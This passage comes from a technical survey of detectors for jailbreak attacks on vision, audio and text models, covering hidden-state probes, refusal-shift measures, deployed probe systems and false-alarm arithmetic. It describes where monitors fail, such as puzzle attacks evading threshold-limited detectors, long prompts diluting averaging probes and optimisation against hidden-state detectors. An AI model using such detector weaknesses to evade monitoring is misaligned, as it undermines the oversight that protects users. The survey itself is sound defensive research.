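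These studies examined states produced by text, and the method may work less well on other states. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an autoencoder on web pages and chats. It captured 63 percent of the variation in new states from such text, but only 30 percent in states from a model's written reasoning. In one case, the explanation correctly reported that the model had found a contradiction, but quoted a sentence the model had never written. States from pictures or links may differ from the training data even more than those from written reasoning do. For now, translation seems better suited to investigating an alarm than to raising one, because an invented mention of a weapon would set off a text filter as easily as a real one.

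### Probes on hidden states

Probes use hidden states that the model computes anyway, so they add little computation. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a learned vector $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability, $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$. Its main weakness is that it may learn to recognise the attacks in its training data and miss new ones.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to avoid this by training without any attacks. They first trained a linear probe at each layer to separate safe from openly unsafe requests, using the hidden state at the last position. The probabilities from all layers with a sufficiently accurate probe form a profile $S$ of the input. A small network then learned to compress and rebuild the profiles of 320 harmless inputs. The anomaly score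 of a new input is the error in rebuilding its profile:

$$\delta = \big\| \hat{S} - S \big\|_2^2$$

The score should be low for familiar harmless profiles and high for attacks. The tests covered six kinds of attack, four based on manipulated prompts or pictures and two on optimised images. Average AUROC was 0.98 for LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.97 for CogVLM. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

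The results are weaker at a threshold an operator might use. The table shows the average percentage of attacks each detector caught when allowed to flag 1 percent of harmless inputs.

| Detector | What it examines | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | Inputs and outputs | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| CIDER | Inputs and outputs | 4.7 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| JailGuard | Answers to altered copies of the input | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
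| GradSafe | Gradients | 9.0 | 64.7 | 17.6 |
| HiddenDetect | Hidden states | 26.5 | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Method of Liang and colleagues | Hidden states | 48.7 | 76.4 | 71.7 |

With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the new method caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models. These attacks hide the request in a puzzle spread over the picture and the text. The method's AUROC for MML on LLaVA was still 0.96. It missed the attacks because a few harmless inputs scored higher than all of them, and the threshold had to be above most of those inputs to stay within the false-alarm limit. GradSafe caught all of the MML attacks on CogVLM and 48 percent on LLaVA, so combining detectors might catch more attacks.

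Liang and colleagues set their practical threshold so that about 10 percent of a held-out set of harmless inputs would exceed it. Harmless questions about art, computing and mathematics scored much lower than the attacks, so the method does not simply flag unfamiliar subjects. But these questions don't sound dangerous, so they don't show whether the method would flag harmless questions that do. The probes' safe training examples came from a set of questions about everyday scenes and the unsafe ones from a list of harmful instructions, so the probes may partly detect the difference between a question and a command.

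Audio models show a similar separation in their hidden states. Liao and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmless recordings from successful jailbreaks. In Qwen2-Audio, the probes separated them increasingly well in the middle and later layers, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero. The other five models they tested behaved similarly. The models apparently represented the risk without refusing, as current vision models often do with harmful pictures.

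Their defence uses a small classifier at a middle layer to switch on extra weights that encourage refusal. Averaged over six models and three sets of attacks, it cut unsafe answers from 17.9 to 0.4 percent. When they left one set of attacks out of training and tested on it, the average was 2.6 percent, but Voxtral Small gave unsafe answers to 10.3 and 13.2 percent of attacks in two of the three sets. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 6.3 percentage points on average, and in Gemma 4 E4B they rose from 10.8 to 21.2 percent. The classifier helped to limit these refusals. In Qwen2-Audio, they rose by 5.3 points with the classifier and by 21.9 points with the extra weights always on.

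These results are for the whole defence, not detection rates for the classifier. The harmless training recordings were synthetic speech, whereas some of the attacks had altered sound or several speakers, so the classifier may partly respond to how a recording sounds. Testing it on harmful and harmless transcripts read by the same synthetic voice would check this.

### Whether probes trained on text work on images

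A probe trained on text may not detect harmful pictures, which are much harder to collect for training than harmful text. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.2 11B Vision, hidden states for harmful and harmless text separated at roughly layers 9 to 20, but those for harmful and harmless pictures did not. This model takes in images through cross-attention, so the result may not apply to models that use soft tokens.

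In soft-token models, a refusal direction computed from text can distinguish safe from unsafe pictures after the centring that D'Incà and colleagues used. An operator should therefore recalibrate a text probe for each channel. Suppose a probe flags scores above 0, and harmless text averages −2 and harmful text +2. If including a picture adds 3 to every score, harmless pictures will average +1 and the probe will flag most of them. Moving the threshold to 3 would correct this without changing the probe.

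Recalibration cannot recover a signal that the probe's direction doesn't capture. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a defence that suppresses unsafe directions, some found in text and some in images. When the defence left out the image directions, the success rate of one optimised-image attack rose from 4.6 to 46.1 percent on Qwen2.5-VL and from 14.8 to 45.7 percent on LLaVA-OneVision. The paper tested a defence rather than a monitor, but a probe that uses only text directions would probably have the same weakness.

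Another approach is to choose a layer where text and the other kind of input already agree. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, scored each layer by how much more similar an image was to its own caption than to other captions. If $u_i$ is the average hidden state for image $i$, and $c_j$ the average for caption $j$, the score is

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos(u_i, c_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\cos(u_i, c_j)$$

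The score was highest at layer 22 of 28 in Molmo-7B for images, and at layer 21 of 32 in LLaMA-Omni 8B for audio. Classifiers at these layers correctly classified 88.3 percent of harmful image prompts and 93.1 percent of audio prompts. The image classifier was trained on 3,024 harmful image-question pairs, so its result does not show that training on text is enough. The audio classifier was trained on text converted into speech, which suggests that text datasets can at least supply the content for training on spoken requests. The image test sets contained harmful prompts, so the 88.3 percent is a detection rate and does not measure false alarms.

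Text probes raise many false alarms even on text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes in four models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these requests. They flagged 38 to 68 percent when run on models further trained to imitate a stronger one. An operator who updates a model therefore has to test the probe again, even if it still ranks requests well.

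### Attention and the effect of removing the input

Attention weights show where a position draws information from. A monitor could add up the weights $a_p$ that the last position gives to the set $C$ of positions filled by the channel:

$$A = \sum_{p \in C} a_p$$

Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix drew attention away from the harmful request, so a sudden shift in attention might be a warning sign. But a harmless question about a photograph should also direct attention to the photograph, and in LLaVA-1.5 most of the early attention to the picture carries almost no content. Researchers also seem not to have run the detection tests on attention that they have run on hidden states.

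Removing the input is a better way to measure its influence. Brito and Baquero took 21 questions that their group of agents had answered correctly and removed the cache of an agent with essential evidence. The answer changed in 10 cases.

The same comparison can reveal a shift towards compliance. In their study of ten vision models, Li and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that usually begin a refusal. If $K$ is the set of those tokens, $q$ the typed request and $z$ the input from the channel, an operator can compute

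$$\Delta = \sum_{t \in K} \pi(t \mid q) \;-\; \sum_{t \in K} \pi(t \mid q, z)$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the input made refusal less likely. For harmful requests in the two-agent system with the mathematics link, the average $\Delta$ is 0.82 − 0.29 = 0.53. Computing $\Delta$ requires no assumption about what a suspicious vector looks like.

Computing $\Delta$ requires processing the request a second time. A transferred cache is meant to avoid that computation, so the operator may have to check only a random sample of requests. $\Delta$ can also be positive for a legitimate reason, as when a photograph shows that an alarming question concerns a toy. And the measure cannot detect a model's failure to recognize a harmful picture. If a user sent a picture of a bomb and asked "How do I make this?", $\Delta$ would be near zero even if the model helped, because the question would rarely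 lead to a refusal by itself. A probe for harmful meaning is better suited to that case.

Training data for probes can reflect the same distinction. Li and colleagues labelled examples by the model's behaviour, comparing harmful requests it refused with safe requests it answered, so that the probe would not merely recognise weapons. Harmful meaning and the tendency to refuse can also diverge, as they did in Xiao and colleagues' tests, so an operator could usefully record a reading of each.

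### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on text prompts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The table shows a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt.

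| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak methods, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
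| Attacks disguised by a language model, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. The same could happen with pictures. If 10 visual tokens show a weapon and score 10 each, while 590 others score −1, the average is −0.8, which looks harmless, although the highest score is 10. The selected probe instead averages over short windows and takes the highest result. But when a probe takes the maximum, every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. One design of this type flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

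Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, sending only the uncertain cases, about 8 percent of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large.

Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), monitors the answer as well as the request. While the model writes, a linear probe takes in the hidden states of all layers at once. The probe's score is a running average over recent tokens, so a single odd token doesn't trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

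The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed 5.5 percent of exchanges to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05 percent. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method worked on all eight target questions. The main results are not broken down by input channel, so they don't show how well the probe handles pictures. Attackers can defeat detectors that rely on hidden states by optimising against them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their own techniques do little to reduce the success of such attacks.

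The model's answer is the easiest place to monitor a continuous channel, because it is text, and harmful instructions look the same in it whether a picture, a link or a cache prompted them. But some answers, such as "mix the two on the left", make sense only together with the input. Cunningham and colleagues found that examining answers in the context of the request halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, compared with separate filters for requests and answers. If the request included a picture, the classifier would need to see that too.

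Judging answers may be no easier than judging requests. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports an average of 72.9 percent on responses, compared with 86.4 percent on prompts. A model's internal signals while it writes may help. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) measures how readily a model would produce a phrase such as "illegal and unethical" partway through its answer. This measure separated harmful from harmless answers in three vision models under image attacks. Any check on the output comes late, which is a particular problem if the model can act through tools before anyone examines what it wrote.

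### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless inputs, and that one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

Only about one alarm in 106 is real, so blocking every flagged input would mostly affect honest users. Catching more attacks would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 1 percent of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. At a rate of 0.01 percent, about half of the alarms would be real.

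A second check can achieve much of this. If it catches 90 percent of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless inputs, about 86 attacks and 100 harmless inputs remain flagged, so 46 percent of the final alarms are real. However, the combined system misses 14 or 15 attacks instead of 5. These figures assume that the two checks make independent errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, so a probe works well in combination with a classifier.

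Looking at accounts instead of single inputs also helps. On average, a user who sends 100 harmless pictures will trigger one alarm, while a user who sends 100 attacks will trigger 95. However, errors tend to repeat for the same user. A chef who often uploads photographs of knives could trigger many false alarms, so repeated alarms are a reason to look more closely, not proof of an attack.

### What to log and test for each channel

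Logs should let an operator reconstruct what entered the model. For an uploaded picture, the original file and the versions of the encoder and adapter are enough to recompute the vectors. Storing the vectors would take about 4.7 megabytes for 576 tokens of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. The hidden states at the last position of all 32 layers take about a quarter of a megabyte. Caches can be far larger, so for most of them keeping a signed digest and the source text is more practical. All these records can contain private information and need the same protection as the conversation.

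| Channel | What to log | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Images and audio | Original file; encoder and adapter versions; harm and refusal readings | Refusal of the same request as text, as a picture or recording, and as words in a picture; effect of a blank picture or silence |
| Prompt embeddings | Caller; digest and norms of the vectors; nearest vocabulary entries | Whether vectors match real words; refusal compared with ordinary text |
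| Links | Versions of both models and the link; training data and method; sampled messages | Refusal with the link, with a text message and with no message, after every retraining |
| Key-value caches | Source text, source model and mapper versions; signature | Refusal with and without transfer and after repeated switches; planted instructions; effect of any cache correction |

The tests for every channel should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and kinds of attack that were absent from the detector's training data. The operator should report the detection rate separately for each kind of attack, at the threshold the service will use, because the average can be high even if the detector misses every attack of one kind.

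The number of harmless test inputs limits how low a false-alarm rate the operator can confirm. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Confirming a rate below 0.01 percent takes about 30,000 harmless inputs with no alarms. Ordinary traffic can supply that many, but someone has to check that the flagged inputs are harmless, and the operator has to repeat the test whenever the model, encoder, link or mapper changes.
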